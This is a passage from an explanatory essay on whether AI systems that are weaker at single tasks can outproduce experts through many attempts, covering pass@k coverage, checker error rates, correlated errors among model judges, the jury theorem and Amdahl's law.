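# AI that is weaker at each task but more productive in total, and whether it can replace people

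## The claim and the terms it uses

Chatbots and coding agents run on large language models, which are artificial intelligence (AI) programs that learn from very large collections of text. They now write software, draft documents and prove theorems. People usually judge these systems by whether they do a given task as well as a specialist would. They can also be judged by their total output, because a model's owner can run thousands of copies at once, cheaply and around the clock. A system that does every task worse than a specialist may still produce more good work in a month.

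A further claim often comes attached: AI is a different kind of intelligence from the human kind, and so it cannot fully replace human experts. That may be right, but it does not follow from the point about volume, and the "and so" in the middle of it needs an argument of its own. Taken apart, the whole thing comes to three questions:

1. Can volume make up for weakness at single tasks?
2. Does AI differ from people in degree, having more or less of the same abilities, or in kind, working in some other way altogether?
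3. If AI does differ in kind, does that prevent it from replacing people?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. Doing more work in total might make up for doing each task less well, whether or not AI works the way people do. A difference in kind between AI and people might or might not protect anyone's job.

### Rates and totals

Suppose an expert works on ten problems a month and solves eight of them, a success rate of 80 per cent. An AI system solves only 2 per cent of the problems it is given, but its operator can give it 10,000 in the same month. The expert has the higher success rate, but the system solves more problems, 200 to the expert's eight.

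The arithmetic is a single multiplication:

problems solved = problems attempted × success rate

The system's success rate is forty times lower than the expert's, so it has to attempt more than forty times as many problems to solve more in total. Here that means more than 400 a month, and it attempts 10,000. Its higher total doesn't mean it is any better at each problem.

The 200 solutions are the system's aggregate output, which means all the usable results that a worker or system produces in a given time or for a given cost. The system also produces 9,800 failures. If these look like solutions, the 200 are usable only once a checker has separated them from the failures. The checker can be a suite of software tests, another model, or a person who reads every answer. The example assumes a checker that makes no mistakes and costs nothing.

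It also assumes that there are 10,000 problems to work on and that they are all worth about the same. If each of the expert's eight solutions is worth more than 25 of the system's, the expert is ahead again. The total also doesn't matter to a client who needs one particular problem solved by Friday. The expert has about an 8 in 10 chance of solving it, while the system has a 1 in 50 chance if nothing more is known about the problem.

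The 2 per cent success rate is also ambiguous. It can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of different problems that the system solves. The two figures are equal in the example because the system tries each problem once, but they can differ once it retries any. If the system has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, a second pass over the 9,800 failures should solve about 196 more. If it instead always solves the 200 easiest problems and never solves the rest, no number of further passes will help. Both systems would have the same 2 per cent success rate after the first month, so the rate alone does not show how many more problems repeated attempts would solve.

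### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms that a machine could take if it greatly outperformed the best human minds across most fields. A speed superintelligence would do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that no number of chimpanzees could do, however long they had.

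*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates this with a baker, who can get better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. It also gives an example in which speed and number have different effects. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one alone.

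The claim about weak but numerous AI systems depends on their number, so it fits Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence, although the systems need not come anywhere near superintelligence. Bostrom thought that collectives do best when a problem breaks into parts that different workers can pursue in parallel and verify separately. He was more doubtful about problems whose parts all depend on one another, and asked whether an office building full of hack writers could produce a book as good as *In Search of Lost Time*. Companies have similar strengths and limits. *Are corporations superintelligent* points out that a company can develop a whole smartphone or serve coffee at thousands of counters at once, because such work splits into pieces that one person can handle, but no amount of hiring would let it write an operating system in a minute.

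Bostrom added that a superintelligence of any one of his three forms could, over time, develop the technology to build the other two. People who use his forms tend to leave out this qualification. If something similar holds for weaker systems, an advantage in number today could help produce an advantage in quality later, and the distinction between the forms would be temporary.

### Good enough, and everywhere

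Bostrom was writing about hypothetical machines. In *Where AI Provides Value* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders asked the more practical question of why anyone would use an AI system that does a job worse than a person. They answered that such a system may still have an advantage in speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

Speed matters where people do a job well but too slowly. For example, people can restore blurred images, but not fast enough to restore a whole video. Scale matters where people do a job well but only in one place at a time. A marketer can predict which advertisement will appeal to one audience, while software makes that prediction for every website and every user. Scope means doing more kinds of things than any one person could. A skilled programmer may write better code than a leading chatbot, and a skilled poet may write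 better verse, but no single person matches the chatbot across all the languages, styles and subjects it handles. Sophistication means taking account of more interacting factors than a person can follow. Schneier and Sanders's example is AlphaFold2, an AI model that predicts how proteins fold into three-dimensional shapes.

Only the first three advantages can make up for a system's weakness at a task, since a system with the advantage of sophistication is already better at it. In the other cases, Schneier and Sanders write, it is enough for AI to be "merely good and fast, or adequate and scalable". They expected organisations to keep relying on specialists for the best code and the most persuasive text, but to be increasingly satisfied with AI wherever a passable version would do.

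They did not think this works everywhere. With a fixed amount of computing power, more scale generally means less sophistication, and wider scope often reduces accuracy. AI also helps little where none of the four dimensions was the obstacle. Companies buy customer service chatbots because the bots scale, but customers often find that the bots keep them from getting help. In the invented example, 10,000 attempts help only if the problem was a shortage of attempts.

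Schneier and Sanders also observed that enough change in degree can become a change in kind. High-frequency trading began as faster trading, but its speed made entirely new strategies possible and created new risks. So knowing that AIs are only faster or more numerous may be a poor guide to how different the results will be.

### Breadth and depth

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that people focus on how smart a single model will be and overlook what many models can do together. A firm can copy a model or merge it with others, which it can't do with an employee. Patel developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was 25 per cent confident that it roughly describes future firms.

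Patel returned to the idea in March 2026 in *Terence Tao*, a conversation with the mathematician. When Patel asked how AI tools had done on open mathematical problems, Tao compared the problems to walls of unknown height in a dark mountain range, and the tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. The machines clear some low walls that nobody had climbed, and they fail at the rest. They cannot jump a little way, catch a handhold, pull others up and jump again from there.

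Patel saw a pessimistic and an optimistic way to interpret this. AI systems cannot solve problems as hard as those people can solve, but they can solve all the problems at the level they do reach, because an operator can assign copies to each one. Nobody can make a million copies of Terence Tao and give each a hundred years of research time. Patel argued that this would be possible with an AI system of human ability, which would make its ability "qualitatively wider and more powerful" than the same ability in a person. A less capable system would have a smaller version of this advantage.

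Tao agreed, and said of AI tools, "They excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth", a distinction many people have repeated since. Breadth here means moderate competence applied to very many problems, and depth means sustained progress on one hard problem, the kind that needs the handholds. He put the tools' success rate on any given problem at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, close to the figure in the invented example. He explained the impressive headlines by saying that the tools "can buy scale" while their users pick out the successes. He wanted science to reorganise so that AI systems map a new field and make the easy observations, and human experts then work on the hard problems that remain.

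The two men largely agreed on the facts, including that copying gives AI an enormous advantage in breadth. How far that advantage goes is still open, and Patel's argument has a gap at the middling level. Copies let a system solve every problem it is capable of solving, but they don't make it capable of solving others. A million copies of a system that always solves the same 200 problems still solve only those 200. In Bostrom's terms, Patel made a strong case for a collective advantage, but that case does not quite justify the word "qualitatively".

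Tao's remark was about the AI tools of that spring, though people easily take it for a law about machines and minds. He called AI complementary "currently", said that satisfactorily replacing all intellectual work would take further breakthroughs, and hoped that science would eventually have both breadth and depth.

### Substitutes and complements

In economics, AI is complementary to a worker when it raises the value of that worker's labour, and a substitute when more of it lowers the need for the worker. Which one it is depends on the work as much as on the AI. If the system in the example solves 200 routine problems and uncovers a few deep ones that only the expert can solve, the expert's time becomes more valuable. If clients had been paying the expert to solve those routine problems, they no longer need to, and the system is a substitute for that part of the expert's work.

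One machine can be both at once, for different people. Tao reminded Patel that "computer" used to be a human occupation, when people drew up tables of logarithms by hand. Electronic computers took over that work, although their way of calculating has almost nothing in common with a clerk's. They were a substitute for the clerks, while the mathematicians who had needed the tables moved on to other problems. This is one narrow case, since making tables is a single well-defined task and an expert's job combines many. But it shows that a difference in kind does not by itself prevent replacement. Anyone who thinks it does for experts has to explain what experts do that the clerks did not.

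### Whether AI is the weaker party

The argument starts from the premise that AI is worse than an expert at each task. This is an empirical claim about particular systems and work, and it can stop being true. In mathematics it had largely stopped being true within months of the conversation between Patel and Tao. On 11 September 2026, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject. It was mainly about the harm that AI companies' race to solve problems could do to mathematics, but it began with the concession that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November Levent Alpöge,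 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its models to prove the hypothesis.

In *Math 2.0*, the slides for an October talk, Tao (2026) described the abilities of AI as "extremely jagged", astounding in some directions and inadequate in others, even within mathematics. He said AI succeeds with proofs because anyone can verify them objectively, they need nothing from the physical world, and there are many good examples to learn from. He found AI much weaker at work that is subjective, depends on interaction with the real world, or offers little data.

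The premise that AI is weaker at each task therefore needs to be checked for each field and as of a stated date. Where it still holds, the first of the three questions is the place to start. Where it no longer holds, AI's greater output adds to its advantage instead of compensating for weaker work, and an expert's case for remaining necessary depends on the answer to the third question.

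## Many attempts at the same problem

In the invented example, retries help only if the system has some chance of solving the problems it has failed. If it does, a short formula gives the size of the improvement.

Let p be the system's chance of solving a problem in one attempt, so that it fails with chance 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, the system fails k times in a row with chance (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

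chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and about 95 per cent after 300. The chances for 100 attempts don't add up to 100 per cent because some attempts succeed when an earlier one already has. To match the expert's 80 per cent on such a problem, the system needs 161 attempts.

If every problem in a set had the same p, the formula would also give the system's coverage, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. Researchers often call this pass@k.

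### Easy and impossible problems

Real problem sets mix easy problems with hard ones. Suppose the system has a 50 per cent chance of solving each of 2 per cent of the problems and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is again 1 per cent, so its first-attempt results look the same as those of a system with a 1 per cent chance on every problem. After seven attempts at each problem, it has solved nearly all the problems it can solve, and its coverage never exceeds 2 per cent. Putting the average into the formula would give an expected coverage of 63 per cent after 100 attempts.

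Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this mistake, using an average success rate for p, never underestimates coverage. Over several attempts, the formula is exact only if all the problems are equally hard for the system. Otherwise it overestimates coverage, because many of the extra successes are on easy problems that earlier attempts had already solved. As the number of attempts grows, coverage approaches the share of problems that the system has any chance of solving.

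Repeated attempts can solve far fewer problems than a model's average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, succeeds in 27 per cent of its attempts at problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated that if the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts at each. Its actual success rates on each problem give 61 per cent, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

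A failed attempt therefore makes it more likely that the problem is one of the impossible ones. In the 2 per cent example, the system has a 1 per cent chance of solving a new problem, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance of solving one it has already failed once.

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, studied how an operator should divide a fixed number of attempts among a large pool of problems. The operator could stay with each problem until the system solves it, but one very hard problem may then use up all the attempts. The operator could instead try each problem once, drop the solved ones and send the rest to the back of the queue. They proved that this rotation solves more problems on average whenever the problems differ in difficulty. The advantage remains with an imperfect checker, as long as its chances of rejecting a right answer and of accepting a wrong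 one add up to less than 100 per cent.

So there is a purely statistical reason to use a weak system for breadth. It would apply equally to a person facing a thousand problems of unknown difficulty, and it is not evidence of what kind of intelligence the system has.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

The best-known measurements of coverage come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested models that are now old. The models tried the same problems many times, with no information passing from one attempt to the next. The title refers to the idea that monkeys hitting keys at random for ever would eventually type any given text.

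The experiments used five sets of tasks. A small and a large version of Llama 3 made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four of the sets: grade-school word problems, the harder MATH questions, mathematical statements to prove in the proof assistant Lean, and programming-contest problems. The fifth set was SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real issues from software projects on GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, made only 250 attempts at each issue, because each attempt took many steps of searching and editing code.

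Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time, a combination of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43 per cent in a single attempt. Some of the smallest models gained the most. Pythia-160M went from 0.27 to 57 per cent on MATH. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 per cent on the contest problems, where every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts.

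Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 per cent of SWE-bench Lite. One attempt per issue cost $39 with GPT-4o and solved 24 per cent, and cost $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 26.7 per cent.

These results are good evidence that many attempts can make up for a model's weakness, but the comparison with 43 per cent depends on the project's test suite, because an issue counted as solved if any of the 250 patches passed it. A developer without such a suite would have had 250 patches and no easy way to tell which to keep. For 11.3 per cent of the issues, the suite could also pass the same code on one run and fail it on another, although the overall result hardly changed when Brown and colleagues left those issues out.

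### Why coverage climbs so slowly

Many of the curves rose by roughly similar amounts with each tenfold increase in attempts, over as many as four orders of magnitude. Brown and colleagues fitted most of them with the equation c ≈ exp(ak^b), where c is coverage and a and b are constants for each model and task. This seems odd at first sight, because each attempt on a single problem multiplies the chance of having failed so far by the same factor, 1 − p, so the curve should rise quickly and then flatten.

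Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the data and found that each problem does behave this way. The slow climb appears only in the average. If the values of p in a set of problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − p)^k is 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10 per cent of the problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1 per cent. If every problem had p = 0.5, 9 attempts would leave only 0.2 per cent. The difference comes from the problems with p close to zero, which are almost the only ones left once k is large.

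In general, if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1), for some positive number b, the share left unsolved after k attempts eventually follows a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild assumptions, the converse, that a power law in the average implies this density of very hard problems. They could therefore forecast the effect of many attempts from the spread of success rates on single attempts, which takes far less computing than tracing the whole curve.

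Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already reproduced the curves from *Large Language Monkeys* with a similar model. It draws each problem's difficulty from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and adds a maximum coverage for each system. The fitted value of b was typically about 0.35. At that value, halving the share of solvable problems still unsolved takes about seven times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another sevenfold increase.

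### Retries and newer models

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, which a program can mark. The research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on the set's three main tiers 32 times for *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29 per cent with one run to 39 per cent with four and 46 per cent with 32. The second run added 5.4 percentage points, while the last sixteen together added 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and let GPT-5 try each 100 more times, but it solved none.

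That does not prove that its chance was zero. Epoch AI gave the example of a problem that takes ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts and needs 709 attempts for an even chance. With twenty steps, it would need about 727,000. A model can be fairly good at each step and still have a tiny chance of completing a long series of them. This is one reason why repeated attempts help a model solve a wider range of problems more easily than they help it solve deeper ones.

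If a checker could confirm each step, the same model would need only about two attempts per step, or some 20 attempts for the ten-step problem. In Tao's image, the jumping machine would then have a handhold, instead of starting from the ground on each attempt. A model can also continue an attempt rather than restart it, but research has not settled which works better. *Large Language Monkeys* left the question open. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) cites constructed cases in which one long chain of reasoning beats many short ones, but also experiments in which longer reasoning stopped helping or made answers worse.

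Epoch AI counted every run of every model it had on record and found that together they had solved 57 per cent of the problems. It guessed that running all those models endlessly would solve less than 70 per cent. This estimate now looks unreliable, partly because of errors in the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which fixed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The 2025 estimate had allowed for errors in 10 per cent. If the answer key is wrong, correct answers don't count, and the problem looks like one that the models cannot solve. Such errors may explain part of the apparent ceiling.

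Models also improved. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the three main tiers and 88 per cent on Tier 4, a smaller set of even harder problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once.

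A single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved four Tier 4 problems that no earlier run of any model had solved, as Epoch AI reported in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Retrying an older model would probably not have achieved this, since GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other run in Epoch AI's collection had solved. The limit on how many problems repeated attempts can solve depends on the model and its tools, and a new model can raise it. The limit is still low on harder sets, at least with a modest budget. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five systems on 68 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them, and the other four systems solved none.

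Improving a model's single attempts can even reduce what it gains from retries. Developers train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, partly by rewarding attempts that a checker accepts. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a side effect of this training called coverage shrinkage, in which a model succeeds more often on its first attempt but solves fewer problems over many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore compares models at 256 attempts as well as at one.

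Suppose training raises the chance of solving an easy problem from 50 to 90 per cent and lowers the chance of solving a hard one from 1 to 0.01 per cent. The average success rate on a single attempt goes up, but the chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Someone who plans to run the model hundreds of times might do better with the version from before this training, even though its single-attempt average is lower.

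### What the checker lets through

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a right answer turns up anywhere among the attempts. To use that answer, someone or something has to recognise it, and a checker can make mistakes in both directions. Let T be the chance that it accepts a right answer and F the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Out of all attempts, a share pT are right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)F are wrong and accepted, so:

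share of accepted answers that are right = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If an AI makes 10,000 attempts with p = 1 per cent, 100 answers are right and 9,900 are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer. If F is 1 per cent, it also accepts 99 wrong answers, so only about 50 per cent of what it accepts is right. If F is 0.1 per cent, it accepts about ten wrong answers, and the share that is right rises to 91 per cent.

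The same checker does far less harm to the work of a stronger system, which gives it fewer wrong answers to misjudge:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Right share of accepted answers, F = 1% | Right share of accepted answers, F = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 99.98% |

A system that relies on volume because it is weak therefore needs a much better checker than an expert does. More attempts cannot raise the share of accepted answers that are right, because the number of attempts is not in the formula. Iyengar derived the chance that the system submits a right answer if it picks one of its accepted answers at random. This equals the share above multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer. With p and F both at 1 per cent, the result is about 44 per cent after 100 attempts and 50 per cent after 300, by which point coverage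 has reached 95 per cent.

This gets worse when some problems are much harder than others. Suppose the earlier system, which has a 50 per cent chance at 2 per cent of the problems and none at the rest, is given 10,000 problems and a checker with F = 1 per cent. After one attempt at each problem, the checker has accepted about 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. If the system instead retries each problem until the checker accepts an answer, up to 100 times, the right answers nearly double to about 198, but the wrong ones rise to more than 6,200, because each retry on an impossible problem gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer.

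### Can a weak model overtake a strong one?

*Large Language Monkeys* used the same tests to accept an answer and to decide whether it was right, so it could not detect false acceptances. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used different tests for each step. It took short programming tasks from two sets, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. It accepted answers that passed the original tests and used the thorough tests to decide whether they were right. On HumanEval, models of varying strength made at least 200 attempts at each task.

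Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were wrong more often than those written by stronger models. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o by retrying until a program passes those tests, even with unlimited computing, because retrying makes it more likely to produce a passing program but doesn't make that program more likely to be correct.

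Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when mistakes do damage. They gave one point for a correct program and deducted zero, one, two, four or eight points for a wrong one that the checker accepted. They treated computing as free. When wrong programs lost points, the best number of attempts was often below ten. When a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number was sometimes zero. The wrong programs that passed were also worse written, and broke the naming and formatting rules in the instructions more often.

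This limit comes from the checker, so it doesn't apply to weak models in general. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, and it would disappear with a checker that never accepted a wrong answer. If a theorem is stated correctly and a proof assistant checks each proof, a weak model can keep trying as long as its owner can pay for more attempts.

Later work by Iyengar seems to point the other way. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those by GPT-4o, a strong one. But GPT-4o also made fewer mistakes, so both findings can hold at once. At these rates, if the strong model were right 90 per cent of the time and the weak one 10 per cent, and the tests accepted every right program, 97 per cent of the strong model's accepted programs would be right, against 88 per cent of the weak one's. Because a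 checker's error rate can differ this much between models, an operator who measures it on one model's answers should measure it again before using the checker on another's.

### How good checkers are

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic checkers, mostly ones that developers use in training. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key rarely accept wrong answers, but in one study they rejected 7 to 14 per cent of right ones, often because of differences in notation. An operator can partly make up for such rejections by running more attempts. Software test suites tend to make the more harmful error of accepting wrong answers. On 28.5 per cent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues, a program that searched for weaknesses in the tests found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed. Even a proof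 assistant confirms only that a proof fits the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

Language models used as checkers can be much worse. In one study of mathematical answers, one accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the right ones. If it had the same error rates when checking a system that is right 1 per cent of the time, only about 2.5 per cent of the answers it accepted would be right.

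Many tasks have neither a test suite nor an answer key, so the system has to choose among its own answers. It can take the most common one, or the one that another model scores highest. Brown and colleagues tried both with the small Llama 3 model on MATH. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the selection method that improved most went only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent correct. Bay and Yearick explained that, with more attempts, the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, further attempts only make the wrong result more certain. In the data they analysed, a smaller Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. It found a right answer to 88 per cent of them, but voting gave a right answer for only 45 per cent and hardly improved after the first 64 attempts.

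The gap persists in more recent experiments on other kinds of work. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage on a hard set of problems from 60.3 to 68.9 per cent, but the share for which the system chose a right answer stayed at about 38 per cent. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested whether models could find the right place to click on a screen. Eight attempts raised coverage by 5 to 11 percentage points over a single answer, but the method for choosing among them captured almost none of that gain.

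### Attempts or checks

If recognising right answers is the difficulty, an operator could run fewer attempts and more checks, but this works only if the extra checks catch different mistakes. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied programming tasks whose descriptions contained a false premise. A model wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. Raising the number of tests from 5 to 30 barely reduced the wrong choices on one set of tasks and reduced them only modestly on another. The paper's explanation is that the evidence from the tests was contaminated, so more of it did not help. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) got better results by changing the method of checking. A model was better at picking the best attempt at long tasks when it gave finer scores, judged each attempt repeatedly and assessed separate criteria.

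Iyengar compared ways of dividing a fixed budget, using published data from 26 models and 175 software agents. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using nine verdicts from language-model judges instead of one changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges, so a majority vote tended to repeat the mistake. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts added 4.8 points when the system had 64 attempts to choose from. Extra verdicts improve the accepted answers only if they raise T by a larger factor than F, which explains both results.

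No fixed recipe did well in every setting. Always using the strongest model lost at least 2.5 points in some setting, and so did always asking for the most verdicts and never asking for more than one. Iyengar's method first measures the models and the checker on a small sample of problems with known answers, then calculates how to split the budget. It came within 0.8 points of the best possible split in every setting.

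The best way to use a checker also depended on the number of attempts. When agents made only one attempt at fixing a software issue, using a model to judge patches lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because it rejected good patches and there were no others to use instead. The method therefore used no checker for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

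## Many agents working together

When an operator retries a problem, each copy of the model works without access to the other attempts. Copies can also work together as agents, which are models that run in a loop and use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. They can pool their answers to one question or divide one job into parts. Pooling adds little when the agents all make the same mistakes, and dividing a job adds little when its parts have to be done one after another.

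### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more likely to be right than one person. His jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers. If every voter is right more than half the time, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a larger group is more likely to choose the right answer, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as it grows.

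Take voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. With three of them, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, at least 51 have to be right:

chance of a right majority = sum over i from 51 to 101 of C(101, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(101 − i) ≈ 98 per cent

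Here C(101, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of 101. On average about 61 voters are right, and the count rarely falls below the 51 needed for a majority, so the majority can be very reliable even when each voter is mediocre. If each voter were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong 98 per cent of the time.

All this depends on the voters' errors being independent. Suppose instead that a quarter of the questions contain a trap that fools every voter, and that on the rest each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of 101 voters is now right only 75 per cent of the time. Adding more voters would not help, because they would fall for the same traps.

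### What a panel's votes are worth

The correlation r between two voters' errors is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. The average of n independent votes has 1/n of the variance of a single vote. If the average correlation between pairs of voters is r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent votes that would be just as precise:

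effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For nine judges with r = 0.44, the result is 9 / 4.52, or about two. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/r, or about 2.3.

In the example with the traps, r is 0.5 and the 101 voters are worth 1.98 independent votes. Their majority is still right 75 per cent of the time, more often than two independent voters of the same ability could be. So the formula measures how much independent evidence a panel's agreement provides, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

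*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine frontier language models was worth about two independent votes, a result that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey of checkers. The models, from seven families, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli took the most common answer among 100 human annotators as the right one. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. When the same models chose the better of two chatbot answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

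Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent mistakes. The majority of these simulated judges was right on about 94 per cent of the sentence pairs, compared with 72 per cent for the real majority and 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their mistakes were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Better ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to more accurate judges, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap.

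People often disagree about the pairs in the sentence task, and Kohli's method counts a sensible reading as a shared error if the models agree on it but most annotators rejected it. This can't be the main reason for the shared errors, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, and the chatbot task came with settled answers. The judges' age is a bigger limitation, since they included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

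Newer models are no more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from competing companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent votes, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five small open models were right only 63 per cent of the time but were worth about 3.5 independent votes.

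### Why better models share more mistakes

The same pattern appears in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues tested whether strong models make similar errors because the only questions they still get wrong are the hardest ones. When they adjusted for how hard each question was for the small open models, the correlation among the strong models barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. They did not find what causes the correlation.

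Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more varied. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-model judges to six frontier ones, the panel went from 1.88 to 3.83 effective votes. But many of the weaker judges' independent opinions were wrong, so the majority's accuracy rose only from 90 to 91.5 per cent, below the 93.3 per cent that the three models from competing companies reached on their own.

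*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results from a task other than judging chatbots, in which 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. The same gap between having a correct answer among the candidates and choosing it appears when one model makes repeated attempts.

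*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, any number of such models would be worth at most 1.3 votes, and a large crowd of people would be worth roughly three to ten. For this kind of work, running more copies of a model cannot provide as much independent judgment as a large crowd of different people does.

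Agents can also criticise one another's answers instead of voting. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2026) models claims circulating among people and language models. True claims come to dominate if each false one has even a small chance of meeting a critic who detects it. But the model assumes this chance, which may be close to zero when the critic makes the same mistake. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a protein-design competition team that divided its agents into coordinators, executors and reviewers. Having separate reviewers helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the reviewers shared assumptions with the agents they were reviewing.

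### Dividing one job

When agents each do a different part of a job, they no longer need to disagree usefully. They need a job that comes apart. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a computation that has to happen in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If s is the sequential share of the work and n is the number of workers, Amdahl's law gives:

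speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

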